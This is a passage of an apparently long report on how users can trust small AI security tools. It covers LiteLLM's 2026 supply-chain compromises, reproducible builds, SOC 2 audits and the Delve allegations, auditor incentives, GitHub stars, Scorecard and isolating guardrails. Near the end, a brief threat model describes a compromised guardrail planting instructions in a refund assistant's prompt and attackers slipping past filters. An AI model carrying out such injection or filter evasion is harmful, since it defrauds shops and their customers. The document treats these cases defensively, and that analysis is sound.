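Eight of the twenty releases still contained a serious flaw. After the attack, the company hired the security firm Veria Labs to audit the gateway and started a bug bounty. In a notice headed *Security Update*, Dholakia and Jaff announced that a bounty participant had found an SQL injection vulnerability in the code that checks users' keys. It affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, which include the eight newest releases on the list. The flaw was in the project's own source code and was unrelated to the March attack.

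The list and the advisory were both accurate. The packages on the list matched their source, but the advisory showed that some of them contained a flaw in that source. A user who took "safe" to cover both the release and the code would have been wrong. The company had also said in March that, based on its investigation so far, nobody could attack the gateway without first logging in. The flaw casts doubt on that, because it is in the code that checks whether a key is valid, which has to handle keys from people who haven't logged in.

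An earlier notice by Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) in *Security Update* listed several other flaws found by the audit and by independent researchers, including one critical flaw and two high-severity ones that required a valid key to exploit. LiteLLM's advisory count thus rose in the weeks after the attack mainly because more people were looking for flaws, and the company fixed the ones they found.

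### The second compromise, in October

*Contained* (Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues, 2026) announced on 21 October 2026 that malicious code had again reached LiteLLM users, this time in version 1.107.0. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the package was on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes, and that several Docker labels pointed to a malicious image for about two and a half hours. The security firm Wiz estimated about 49,000 downloads, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026).

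The defences from the spring were mostly in place. According to *LiteLLM*, a report in the German trade magazine *IT-Administrator*, the project published through a private repository with trusted publishing, signed its images and normally allowed only one account, tied to a specific office laptop, to release new versions. But that week the team had loosened the single-account rule so that two engineers could deliver daily bug fixes.

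The attackers took control of the pipeline itself, so they no longer needed to steal a publishing key. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces the attack to a master key that someone at the company had put in a public repository in May. The Vanguard USA adds that the team noticed the mistake and marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but never cancelled that one. In October, the attackers used the key to get the GitHub credentials of one of the organisation's owners, and from there the credentials of two engineers.

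The attackers used the owner's credentials to switch off a protection and make the pipeline pull source code from "Berri-AI/litellm" instead of the real "BerriAI/litellm". They used a second person's credentials to approve the release and a third person's to delete the logs. The pipeline then built and signed the malicious version as usual. IT-Administrator notes that the official source code for version 1.107.0 was clean, as it had been in March.

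Requiring one person to approve another's release protects against a single stolen account or dishonest employee, but not against an attacker who holds both people's credentials. The old rule, which depended on one physical laptop, might have stopped this attack, although the attackers had owner-level access and could perhaps have removed that rule too.

About four and a half hours after the theft, the attackers began testing whether stolen Amazon cloud keys gave them access to AI models. Attackers use such access to run models at the victim's expense. The malicious code also searched for the model suppliers' keys that LiteLLM stores in its database.

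### What provenance and reproducible builds add

A signature shows whose key signed a package, but not what went into the package. Provenance adds a signed record of the source and the build process. After the March attack, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) planned to produce such records under SLSA, an industry framework that sets requirements for provenance.

In March, a user who insisted on a valid build record would have rejected the malicious packages, because they hadn't come from LiteLLM's pipeline. In October, the pipeline was genuine, so whether the check exposed the problem would have depended on what the record contained and how carefully the user read it. Build records for the October Docker image named "Berri-AI/litellm" as the source. A program that compared this with the correct name would have detected the extra hyphen, but a person could easily miss it. A record that stated only which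 pipeline ran, and not where it got the source, would have looked normal.

A reproducible build provides a stronger check. The project publishes its source and exact build instructions, and anyone who follows them gets a bit-for-bit identical package. Independent builders can then compare their result with the published package without trusting the maker's machines or keys. All three malicious LiteLLM releases would have failed this comparison, because they contained malicious code that wasn't in the source. LiteLLM later ran a looser version of this test itself when it reviewed its old releases.

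The comparison is useful only if it happens before installation. A user who installs new versions as soon as they appear will usually do so before any independent builder has rebuilt them. Neither LiteLLM attack lasted more than about three hours, so waiting a day would have avoided all three malicious releases. Waiting also delays urgent repairs by a day, so it makes sense to shorten the wait when a new version fixes a flaw that attackers are already using.

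The backdoor in xz, a compression tool found on most Linux systems, shows a limit of these checks. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to the project for more than two years, became a trusted maintainer, and in early 2024 released two versions with a hidden way into affected machines. One necessary part of the attack was in the release files but not in the public repository, so comparing the two would have shown a suspicious difference. But most of the malicious code was in the repository, disguised as test data, and Jia Tan was authorised to publish the releases, so the signatures were genuine. As with McMahon's frozen computer, the first clue was a change in performance. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor because logins had become about half a second slower.

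In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a backdoor that reading the source code would not reveal. A compiler translates source code into a program the machine can run. Thompson altered one so that it added a secret password whenever it compiled the Unix login program, then altered it again to insert both changes whenever it compiled a new version of itself. After that, he could delete the changes from the compiler's source, and every new compiler built with the altered one would still contain them, even though the source of both programs was clean. He concluded: "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

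Reproducible builds don't reveal Thompson's attack if every builder uses the same altered compiler, because they all get the same altered result. David A. Wheeler later described a way to detect it by building the suspect compiler with a second, unrelated one and comparing the results. For a small AI security tool, an attack like Thompson's is much less likely than a stolen key. Simpler attacks harmed LiteLLM's users twice.

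When a guardrail is itself a model, a more common gap is that outsiders can rarely rebuild it to check how it was trained. Most of what the user downloads is a file of weights, and the equivalent of its source code is the training data and process. Many makers don't publish the data, and repeating the training on other hardware rarely gives exactly the same numbers. A signature or hash can show that the user has the file the maker released, but not that the file came from the training the maker describes.

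## Certificates and the independence of auditors

When attackers replaced LiteLLM's packages in March 2026, the company was advertising SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certification to its business customers. Large companies often ask for one or both before they buy software, because they can't inspect every supplier. Both cover how an organisation works, so an auditor can complete either audit without reading the tool's code for flaws, attacking its filter or rebuilding its packages.

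### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 examine

SOC 2 is a report that independent accountants write under the standards of the AICPA, the American professional body for accountants. According to TechInformed's summary of the AICPA's wording, they examine controls relevant to security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. A control is a rule or mechanism meant to reduce a risk, such as requiring a second person to approve every code change. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. It covers how an organisation identifies risks, assigns responsibility for them and corrects failures.

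| | SOC 2 Type 1 | SOC 2 Type 2 | ISO 27001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor examines | Whether the design of the controls is suitable | The design, and whether the controls worked in practice | Whether the organisation's management of information security meets the standard |
| Time covered | One date | A past period, usually three to twelve months | A certificate lasts three years, with yearly checks |
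| Who issues it | An independent accounting firm | An independent accounting firm | A certification body |
| What a customer can read | A description of the controls and an opinion on them | The same, plus the auditor's tests and their results | A short certificate stating its scope |

Suppose a company requires two people to approve every change. For a Type 1 report, the auditor checks that the rule exists and that the company's systems enforce it on the chosen date. For Type 2, the auditor also checks a sample of changes from the past six months for both approvals. Neither type of report covers whether the changes were any good.

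A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion and can include reservations, so a company that calls itself "SOC 2 certified" may have a report that lists failures. The company also chooses most of its own controls because the criteria mainly state goals, so two gateways with clean reports can have very different release processes.

An auditor may confirm that a company scans its code and pays for a yearly penetration test, but the company's gateway could still contain a serious flaw. The detection claim is even further from what these audits cover. Processing integrity comes closest, but it is optional, and the auditor would still examine the company's procedures rather than count missed attacks, so a company whose guardrail misses most prompt injections could get a spotless report. An audit gives the release claim some support if the controls cover publishing keys and the auditor tested those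 controls.

### The allegations against Delve

LiteLLM described itself on its enterprise page as certified under SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001, and it offered the reports to customers on its enterprise plan. According to TechInformed, TechCrunch reported two days after the attack that Delve had handled the certification work. Delve is a start-up whose software collects evidence for audits, and it also introduces customers to auditors.

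By 19 March, five days before the attack, an anonymous writer had accused Delve of selling fake compliance. The writer, DeepDelver (2026), claimed in *Delve* to work for one of the company's customers and to have compared information with people at others. They began doing so after a few hundred customers were told by email that Delve had left their audit reports in a publicly accessible spreadsheet.

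DeepDelver alleges that Delve gave customers ready-made records of board meetings and security exercises that never took place, wrote the auditors' conclusions itself, and relied on audit firms that signed without checking. The writer also alleges that their company got a public "trust page" before doing any work, and that the page listed a penetration test and data-recovery drills that the company never did.

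According to DeepDelver, Delve first asked the customer for $15,000 and settled for $6,000, including ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the whole $6,000 had gone to the test, that would be $30 an hour, with nothing left for either audit. Delve also allegedly told the customer that none of its clients had ever failed an audit. That could be innocent, because companies usually put off an audit until they expect to pass, but it would mean that a pass doesn't help a buyer tell good applicants from bad ones.

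WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* cites DeepDelver's count of the leaked reports, in which 493 of 494 had nearly identical text. All 259 Type 2 reports contained the same typing error, and the same meaningless keystrokes appeared as test data for 259 unrelated companies. WeMoral, which sells whistleblowing software, treats the allegations as proven, although they have not been.

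Delve denies that it fakes evidence or signs audit reports. It says its software helps customers organise evidence, and independent, licensed firms then issue the reports and certificates. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve attributed the similarities to standard industry templates. Templates are a good explanation for identical opinions, because auditors follow model wording, but they don't explain identical nonsense in the test data well, if the leaked files are genuine. Even if Delve signs nothing, that would not refute the allegation that others signed what Delve had written.

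On 24 March, the day of the LiteLLM attack, Delve offered its customers free new audits and penetration tests. In an April video, its founders apologised for the inconvenience and said that a malicious actor had bought access under false pretences and taken internal data. Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory, and several customers announced they were leaving. None of this establishes wrongdoing by Delve, since investors and customers can act on suspicion.

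### Lawsuits and the accountants' response

ComplianceHub.Wiki describes a proposed class action in Texas against Delve, Mercor and the maker of LiteLLM. Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers, had confirmed a breach through LiteLLM that may have exposed company and user data (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The complaint alleges that Delve fabricated at least 494 reports and that LiteLLM used certifications obtained through Delve to reassure users such as Mercor. That figure matches the leaked set, so on this point the complaint probably repeats DeepDelver and adds no independent evidence.

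WeMoral mentions another class action, filed in California on 21 April. No court appears to have ruled on the allegations, and no regulator appears to have published findings about Delve.

Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes May 2026 guidance for peer reviewers, the accountants who inspect other firms' work. The guidance concerns audit firms that use outside platforms to produce SOC 2 reports in large numbers. A firm's work doesn't meet professional standards if its reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical across clients because it hasn't considered each client's risks. The article doesn't name Delve, so it can't count as a ruling against the company, but it does show that the AICPA considered copied audits a serious enough risk to change its inspections.

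Even if every allegation about Delve were true and LiteLLM's report were worthless as evidence, LiteLLM might still have had the controls the report described.

### LiteLLM's new report

Six days after the attack, Dholakia announced in *LiteLLM + Vanta* that LiteLLM would renew both certifications with Vanta, a rival of Delve, and was looking for independent auditors. Any company in LiteLLM's position would have wanted a new report, whatever it thought of the old one, so the change of supplier is weak evidence for the Texas complaint's claim that LiteLLM implicitly admitted the old certificates were inadequate.

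LiteLLM's later notice, *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*, says that an independent auditor validated the new report. It doesn't name the auditor or give the period covered, but customers can get the report, which should include both. The notice says that the report completes the recertification announced in March, but doesn't mention ISO 27001, which was part of that announcement. A customer who needs the ISO certificate should ask for it separately.

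### Whether a sound certificate would have prevented the compromise

It is still unclear whether the old certificates were sound, but even a sound one probably wouldn't have stopped the March attack, which relied on an unpinned Trivy scanner that could read the publishing keys. The SOC 2 criteria don't require a company to pin its scanner to an exact version. Criterion CC 9.2 covers the management of suppliers, but a company may not think of a free scanner as a supplier. An auditor could even have counted Trivy in LiteLLM's favour, because regular scanning for known flaws is a common control.

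A careful auditor might still have asked who could publish packages and where the keys were kept. If that had led LiteLLM to separate the keys from the scanner, the attack would have failed. Whether an auditor asks these questions depends more on their curiosity and technical skill than on the standard.

The reports may not have covered the free package. LiteLLM offered them to enterprise customers, and the company said its hosted service was unaffected in March. If the auditor examined only the hosted service, the reports could have been accurate, but a user of the free package would still have been wrong to rely on them.

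The October compromise involved failures closer to what auditors routinely check. Someone had marked an exposed master key for cancellation but never cancelled it, and auditors often test whether companies remove access on time. The team had also loosened the rule that only one account could publish. If the looser rule applied for one week of a six-month audit period, and the auditor sampled 25 releases at random from releases spread evenly over the 26 weeks, the chance that none came from that week would be (25/26)^25, or about 38%. Because a Type 2 auditor looks back over a period, the report might also have recorded the lapse only after the attack.

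Some people who installed the malicious packages had probably never seen a certificate, because they got LiteLLM through another component, as Callum McMahon did.

### How much checking the auditors receive

The company that wants a clean SOC 2 report chooses the auditor and pays for the work. Its customers rely on the report but usually have no say in either. An auditor known to be strict may lose business to a fast and cheap one, and the client has little reason to complain about an easy audit.

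Professional rules are meant to counter this. TechInformed notes that the AICPA expects auditors to be independent both in fact and in appearance, and peer reviewers inspect a sample of each firm's work. Under the May 2026 guidance, a reviewer who sees warning signs, such as implausibly short audits, will often compare about five SOC 2 files handled by different partners. Copied text should show up quickly. A well-written report on controls that the auditor never tested would be harder to catch, because the reviewer compares documents and doesn't examine the client's systems.

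New firms also go a long time without inspection. Lema AI's *The gap in AICPA peer review for new CPA firms* points out that a firm's first peer review is ordinarily due 18 months after it enrols. Until then, a customer who checks the firm's enrolment learns only that it is due to be reviewed.

Customers can do some of the checking themselves. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* recommends asking whether an audit report covers the systems the customer depends on, when the tests took place, what has changed since then and whether the auditor had a conflict of interest. It also says that a report of no incidents across dozens or hundreds of organisations should make readers curious. KPMG's *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) likewise advises readers to judge the scope and rigour of the tests. The advice is sensible, although KPMG sells audits and so benefits if customers look down on cheap ones. For a gateway,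 the most useful evidence is a test of who can publish a release, with its result.

### Trust seals and adverse selection

Companies with a lenient certificate can be less trustworthy than those without one if the companies that most need to reassure buyers are also the least trustworthy. Economists call this adverse selection, where the terms of an offer attract the wrong applicants.

Suppose there are 1,000 suppliers, 900 sound and 100 unsound. Sound suppliers often have a good reputation already, so only 10% of them apply for a seal, while 40% of the unsound ones do. If the certifier approves everyone who pays, 90 sound and 40 unsound suppliers get the seal. About 31% of the suppliers with a seal are then unsound, compared with 7% of those without one.

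A strict certifier can reverse this. If it rejects 90% of the unsound applicants and none of the sound ones, only 4 of the 94 approved suppliers are unsound, or about 4%. In this example, the certifier has to reject more than three quarters of the unsound applicants before the seal becomes a good sign. Even if it rejects half of them, 18% of the approved suppliers are unsound, compared with 10% of all suppliers.

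In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (2011), Benjamin Edelman found this pattern among websites. He studied TRUSTe, whose seal was supposed to show that a site respected its visitors' privacy. He judged which sites deserved trust using data from SiteAdvisor, which tested sites automatically, for example by checking their downloads for spyware and by giving them new email addresses to see how much spam arrived.

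About 5.4% of the sites with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 2.5% of the sites without one. Certified sites also did worse when Edelman compared only complex commercial sites. This makes it less likely that they did worse just because they were more complex and had more opportunities to misbehave. A site that offers no downloads, for example, can't distribute spyware.

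Most certified sites were trustworthy, and the study doesn't show that the seal made any site less honest. Edelman found no such pattern for a rival seal from the Better Business Bureau, which had stricter requirements. This fits the idea that the first certifier's leniency was the problem, though two seals are too few to establish it.

In 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission charged that TRUSTe had skipped its promised yearly checks in more than 1,000 cases between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe settled and paid $200,000. The charge covers a later period than most of Edelman's data, but it supports his view that some seal holders received little scrutiny.

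### The experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when someone other than the client chooses and pays the auditor comes from factories in Gujarat, India. The state required highly polluting plants to hire an outside auditor every year to measure their pollution and report to the regulator. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement.

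The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half, chosen at random, kept the usual system. For the other half, the researchers changed several things at once:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- The auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Engineers revisited some of the plants and repeated the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their reports were.

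Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, when the true share was 59%. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit, as one would expect if auditors made up numbers for clients who needed to pass.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Some auditors worked at both groups of plants in the same year, and they reported more honestly only where the new rules on payment and checking applied. The difference therefore can't come simply from the reformed group having more honest auditors.

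The plants' emissions also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group (the standard deviation measures how much pollution readings varied). This is a modest improvement, and the largest reductions were at the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk from the regulator.

The researchers changed everything at once, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed. Central payment might have achieved little without repeated measurements, since an auditor with a guaranteed fee could invent readings instead of taking them.

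### How far the evidence applies to software

Many large customers require a SOC 2 report from every supplier, so sound companies need one as much as unsound ones. This weakens the kind of adverse selection Edelman found, and his result therefore applies less directly to SOC 2. Adverse selection could still occur in the choice of auditor, because a company with poor controls gains the most from a lenient one. Comparing later security failures among clients of different audit firms could test this, but the reports are mostly confidential.

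The Gujarat experiment concerns the same conflict of interest as software audits, where the client usually chooses and pays the auditor. But the Gujarat auditors took measurements that an engineer could repeat. In software, some claims are much easier to recheck than others.

**The release claim.** Repeating a reproducible build is an even better check than a second smoke measurement, because the two results should agree exactly.

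A second tester can check a guardrail's detection claim by sending the same prompts to the same version and comparing the verdicts. The second tester also needs new prompts to find out whether the first chose an easy set.

If a second team auditing the code finds a flaw the first missed, the first may have been careless, dishonest or just unlucky. Paying these auditors according to how often their reports match would be risky, because both teams could be paid well for reporting only obvious flaws.

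A second auditor can also recheck controls, for example by looking at whether the publishing key is still in the scanner's environment or by asking for a different sample of approvals. The AICPA's peer reviewers could come closer to the Gujarat system if they repeated a few tests at the client instead of comparing files.

Central payment already exists on a small scale. Alpha-Omega, for example, paid for the Ada Logics review. Such a fund could assign auditors at random and pay a second team to re-examine a few projects. The cost would be a problem for tools with two maintainers, but they could hardly pay for an audit themselves.

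Nobody has shown that such an arrangement would make software safer. The plants in Gujarat cleaned up partly because a regulator could punish them. A small project may lose users over a bad audit report, but only if they read it, and the maintainers may lack the time to fix what the auditors found.

### Legal attestation of open-source software

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of products with digital parts, allows open-source software itself to be certified. Article 25 lets the European Commission set up voluntary programmes in which developers, users or third parties assess an open-source program against some or all of the law's requirements. The programmes are meant to help manufacturers, who must by law take due care in checking the open-source components they build into their products.

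Such an attestation could be more relevant to the claim about the code than SOC 2 is, because the law's requirements concern products. For example, a product must come without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and its maker must handle newly reported ones. But a program can meet the first requirement because nobody has examined it, and the requirements don't set a detection rate for guardrails.

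The attestation programme under Article 25 can't start until the Commission adopts further rules, which it doesn't appear to have done yet. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since September 2026, and most of their other duties begin in December 2027. Developers who publish free software outside commercial activity don't have a manufacturer's duties, so a volunteer team could ignore the attestation unless the companies that use its tool ask for one. If the programme lets developers assess their own software, a third party's attestation will deserve more weight than a developer's own, particularly if the developer didn't choose or pay the third party.

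Illinois and California also have rules about outside auditors of AI, but the rules apply to large AI developers and don't cover small projects that publish guardrails, gateways or scanners.

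## How users decide to trust software nobody has audited

Many small security tools have neither an audit nor a certificate, and most of their users won't pay for one. Silicon Republic's *New GitHub fund aims to improve open-source security* (2024) cites GitHub's figure that only 6% of organisations investing in open source prioritise comprehensive security audits. The others mostly have to judge a tool by visible signs such as its popularity or how often its makers update it.

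### What developers and maintainers say they look at

*Dependency Update Strategies and Package Characteristics* (2023) summarises a survey of 115 developers, who said they choose the packages their programs depend on for active maintenance, stable code, frequent releases, ease of use, performance, popularity, licence and cost. It also covers an interview study of 25 practitioners, who preferred libraries that were safe to use and didn't bring in many other packages. But developers can't tell whether a library is safe as easily as they can check when it was last released.

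The engineers interviewed for *TrustSECO* (2021) put a lot of weight on the community around a package. One looked at how fast known problems get resolved. Another said a project with one or two maintainers may well stop because of events in their personal lives, and a third gave little weight to 3,000 contributors if one person had written nearly all the code. These are sensible ways to judge whether a package will still have maintainers next year, but they are much weaker evidence of whether a guardrail catches attacks.

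Maintainers also have to decide whom to trust, because strangers send them code. Wermke, Wöhler and colleagues (2022), in *Committed to Trust*, interviewed 27 founders, maintainers and contributors of open-source projects and found that security measures and ways of establishing trust varied widely. *Security of open source software* (Theobald, 2022), an account from the institute where Wermke worked, adds that most of the interviewees knew about the danger of suspicious or poor contributions. Some large projects have teams to review contributions and handle incidents. Small projects usually have at least one contact person, and they seem to deal with security problems only when they occur. They also want to make it easy for newcomers to take part, which limits how strictly they can vet them.

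*Best Practices in Security Software*, a set of reading notes, quotes the study's definition of a trustworthy contributor as someone who doesn't act with malicious intent, even if their code has errors. A maintainer who trusts a contributor in this sense is vouching for their motives, not their code. Maintainers can misjudge motives, as the xz backdoor showed. The study's 27 interviews show the range of practices but not how common each one is. Wermke first wanted to measure the security of projects directly but found that the data didn't exist.

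*A Mixed-Methods Study of Open-Source Software Maintainers* (2024) surveyed 80 maintainers of projects in GitHub's database of security advisories and interviewed 22. Some left GitHub's security features off because they didn't know about them or thought them unnecessary. Some still let people report vulnerabilities in public, or ignored the reports, even though their projects had been vulnerable before. So a security policy doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on a report.

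### What GitHub stars measure

GitHub users press a star button to bookmark a project or show appreciation. Developers often use star counts to choose software, although the counts correlate only moderately with use. Sellers offer stars in batches, usually of 50 or 100.

*Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) looks for two patterns that suggest fake stars in GitHub's public activity records from July 2019 to December 2024. In the first, an account stars one project, does almost nothing else and never returns. In the second, a group of at least 50 accounts stars the same ten or more projects, with at least half the group starring each project within 30 days. Real users rarely act together like this, but a seller who uses many accounts to deliver stars quickly can hardly avoid it.

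This produced about 6.0 million suspected fake stars, or just under 2% of all stars in the period. Fake accounts also star well-known projects to look normal, so the researchers then looked for projects that had probably sought the stars. They kept projects that had more than 50 fake stars in a single month, where those made up more than half of that month's stars, and where fake stars were more than 10% of the project's total. That left 18,617 projects and about 301,000 accounts. In July 2024, the worst month, about one in six projects that gained 50 or more stars had a fake-star campaign of this kind.

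Nobody can confirm from public data that a star is fake, so the researchers tested the method indirectly. The method detected 81% of the projects in a known malware campaign. By January 2025, 90% of the projects it had flagged were gone from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample. Some of the flagged projects that remain may be innocent.

Most of the deleted projects had names that suggested pirated software, cryptocurrency bots or game cheats, and He and colleagues infer that these were mostly malware in disguise. Among about 580 surviving projects they classified by hand, AI was the largest category after spam and phishing, with 96 projects. Many of these were start-up products or code for academic papers. Only 229 of the 18,617 projects were linked to a package in a public index, so a developer who installs an established package is unlikely to encounter one of them.

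Buying stars did little to attract real ones. A 1% increase in fake stars was associated with 0.07% more real stars the next month, about a fifth of the effect of real stars, and after two months the effect turned slightly negative. The later decline may have other causes, since maintainers of failing projects may be more likely to buy stars.

He et al. advise against using GitHub stars alone for important decisions. For a security tool, even genuine stars are poor evidence, because a person can star a guardrail without reading its code, testing its filter or installing it.

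### How Scorecard builds its score

Scorecard, a free program from OpenSSF, rates how a project is run rather than how popular it is. It checks a repository for up to 18 practices and scores each from 0 to 10. The overall score is an average that weights critical checks at 10, high-risk checks at 7.5, medium-risk checks at 5 and low-risk checks at 2.5. The average leaves out inconclusive checks.

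Here is the calculation for an imaginary two-person project, with only seven of the checks.

| Check | Weight | Score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dangerous build scripts | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Active maintenance | 7.5 | 10 | 75 |
| Review of code changes | 7.5 | 0 | 0 |
| No known unfixed vulnerabilities | 7.5 | 10 | 75 |
| Security policy | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| Fuzzing | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Licence | 2.5 | 10 | 25 |
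| Total | 45 | | 325 |

The project's score is 325 / 45, or 7.2. Without the security policy it would be 6.1, so its developers can gain more than a point by adding one text file. The project also gets full marks for having no known vulnerabilities, but it would get the same marks if nobody had looked for any.

Real scores are usually much lower. *Operationalizing Research Software for Supply Chain Security* (2026) reports a median of 3.9 for projects of the Apache Software Foundation, a long-established host of open-source software, and 2.9 for research software. The maintenance check accounts for part of this. According to *Forecasting the Maintained Score from the OpenSSF Scorecard* (2026), a project gets the top mark if it has had at least one change a week over the past 90 days, and 75.9% of packages on PyPI scored 0 in one analysis. Those packages may include small programs that are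 finished and work well.

Scorecard never runs the tool, so none of its checks measures detection. Some are relevant to the release claim. For example, one looks for unpinned dependencies in build scripts. This kind of weakness let the altered Trivy scanner into LiteLLM's pipeline, but the check would catch it only in the file types it reads.

### Whether better practices go with fewer vulnerabilities

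In *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?*, Zahan, Shohan and colleagues (2022) found that packages with higher scores had more reported vulnerabilities, the opposite of what they expected. Among 2,422 JavaScript and Python packages, each additional point was associated with about half a vulnerability more. The score explained only about 4% of the variation in vulnerability counts.

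Vulnerability reports might rise with better security practices for several reasons. The packages in the study averaged 72 million downloads a year, and popular packages attract more researchers and attackers. They may also have more developers, who write more code and have more capacity for better procedures. The procedures can also reveal flaws, since reviewers find some and a security policy gives outsiders a place to report others. Finally, the researchers compared recent scores with every vulnerability ever reported, so a high score may reflect improvements a project made after a year with many reports.

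Every package in the study had at least one reported vulnerability, so the study can't show whether good practices help a project avoid having any.

Zahan and Williams (2025), in *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption*, tried to fix these problems in a study of 146,951 JavaScript repositories. They counted only vulnerabilities that were open at the time, including those in dependencies, and accounted for each project's age, size, downloads, contributors and number of dependencies. This time, higher scores were associated with fewer vulnerabilities. The size of the effect is less clear. Zahan and Williams interpret their main figure as 1.4 fewer vulnerabilities per point, but their model uses logarithms, so the same figure would mean a drop of about 75% per point.

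Part of the effect may also be circular. The vulnerability counts came from Scorecard's own check for open vulnerabilities, which is normally part of the total score. Unless the researchers removed that check from the score, a project with many open vulnerabilities would have scored lower for that reason alone.

Other results were mixed. When Zahan and Williams compared similar repositories, those with higher scores took about 75 days longer to replace vulnerable dependencies. Repositories that reviewed code changes had more unfixed vulnerabilities, which the researchers attribute to reviewers finding more of them. But finding more vulnerabilities would better explain a high number of past reports than a high number still unfixed.

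A low score can still be useful if the user looks at the individual checks. An unprotected main branch or a dangerous build script is a specific problem that someone can confirm and fix. The total score is harder to use, as are the totals from newer indexes. *DCI* (2026), for example, combines nine factors into one trust score, with weights from a survey of ten developers.

### A funded programme for 67 projects

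GitHub's *Securing the AI software supply chain* (2026) reports on an earlier round of the training fund that OpenClaw later joined. The round involved 67 projects and 98 maintainers and cost $670,000. One participant was evcc, which makes software for charging electric cars. Its *Strengthening Security with the GitHub Secure Open Source Fund* (2026) describes roughly 20 video sessions in September 2025, with practical tasks in between.

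By the end, 99% of the 67 projects had GitHub's core security features switched on. This matters if many maintainers leave them off because they don't know about them. Most of the more impressive figures cover all 138 projects from three rounds, which together published 191 new CVE records, found and dealt with more than 600 leaked secrets, and stopped more than 250 others from leaking.

All of these figures come from GitHub, which runs the programme, and there was no control group. A committee chose the projects from those that applied, so the maintainers probably cared about security already and might have made some of the changes anyway. The 191 records could mean that the training helped people find old flaws, or that large projects publish many records every year. The leaked secrets are more convincing, because anyone who finds a working key can use it until the owner cancels it. The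 second attack on LiteLLM, in October 2026, began with a leaked key that nobody had cancelled. (The first, in March, came through the altered Trivy scanner.)

GitHub could measure the programme's effect by choosing at random among equally suitable applicants and, a year later, comparing the projects it accepted with those it didn't. Until then, taking part shows that a project's maintainers spent three weeks on security with expert help, which is modest evidence for the claims about its code and releases.

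### How users can need less trust

Theobald recounts how the maintainer of node-ipc, a widely used software module, added code in March 2022 that deleted files on computers with Russian and Belarusian internet addresses. Checking who had published the update wouldn't have helped, because it came from the module's real maintainer. Running the module in a container without access to the rest of the machine would have limited the damage to files inside the container.

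A guardrail needs access to the text it checks, but if its model runs locally, it needs no internet connection, no keys and no files except its own. The online shop with the refund assistant could run it as a separate service in a container with no outgoing connections. The shop's code would send it text and accept only "allow" or "block" in return. If the code also accepted rewritten text, a malicious guardrail could plant instructions in the assistant's prompt. With these limits, the worst a compromised guardrail could normally do is let attacks through or block customers. The shop also has to decide what happens when the guardrail crashes or takes too long, since letting every message through unchecked gives attackers a reason to overload it.

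Other tools need more access. A gateway needs keys to the models, but the shop can give it separate keys with a low spending limit and no access to anything else. A model file scanner can run on a machine that holds no passwords, and the shop can load the model there first in case the scanner has missed something. Red-team tools can use test accounts.

Developers don't always consider what a package can do. In the survey for *What's in a Package?* (2024), 44.6% said they would consider how many security-sensitive functions a package calls, but only 19.1% would choose the package with the fewest. The choice was hypothetical, and real choices may differ.

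**Trial without blocking.** The shop can also send the guardrail a copy of each request and record the verdict without acting on it. After a few weeks, the shop knows how many ordinary customers the guardrail would have blocked. It learns much less about missed attacks. If one request in 1,000 is an attack, somebody who reads 1,000 allowed requests should expect to find at most one missed attack. The shop therefore has to add its own attacks. The guardrail needs the same isolation during the trial as afterwards, because it already reads customers' messages.

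The strongest protection may be outside the guardrail. If the order system limits automatic refunds to $50 each and 20 a day, an attacker who gets past every filter can take at most $1,000 a day.

### A guardrail that nobody has attacked or audited

Suppose two people publish a guardrail for customer-support assistants. It has 3,000 lines of Python and a small classifier with open weights. The repository has a security policy, 400 stars and a request to attack and audit the tool. After six months, nobody has reported anything. In the makers' own test, the guardrail caught 188 of 200 attacks and flagged none of 200 harmless requests.

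The lack of reports means almost nothing, because the makers don't know whether anyone tried. The table lists other evidence the shop could use.

| | Code claim | Detection claim | Release claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence available | Public code, no advisories | The makers' test | A package on PyPI under the makers' account |
| What a user could check in a day | The code that handles files, connections and errors; results from automated scanners | Verdicts on past requests and on newly written attacks | Whether the package matches the source |
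| What stays unknown | Subtle flaws, and most flaws in dependencies | How it holds up against someone who studies the weights | How well the makers protect their accounts, and how they trained the classifier |

The claim that the release matches the source is the easiest to check. A Python package like this is normally a ZIP archive, so an engineer can unpack it and compare each file with the source, probably in less than an hour. If the files match, the shop keeps that copy and installs only from it. The check covers only that version of the guardrail, not later versions or the packages it depends on.

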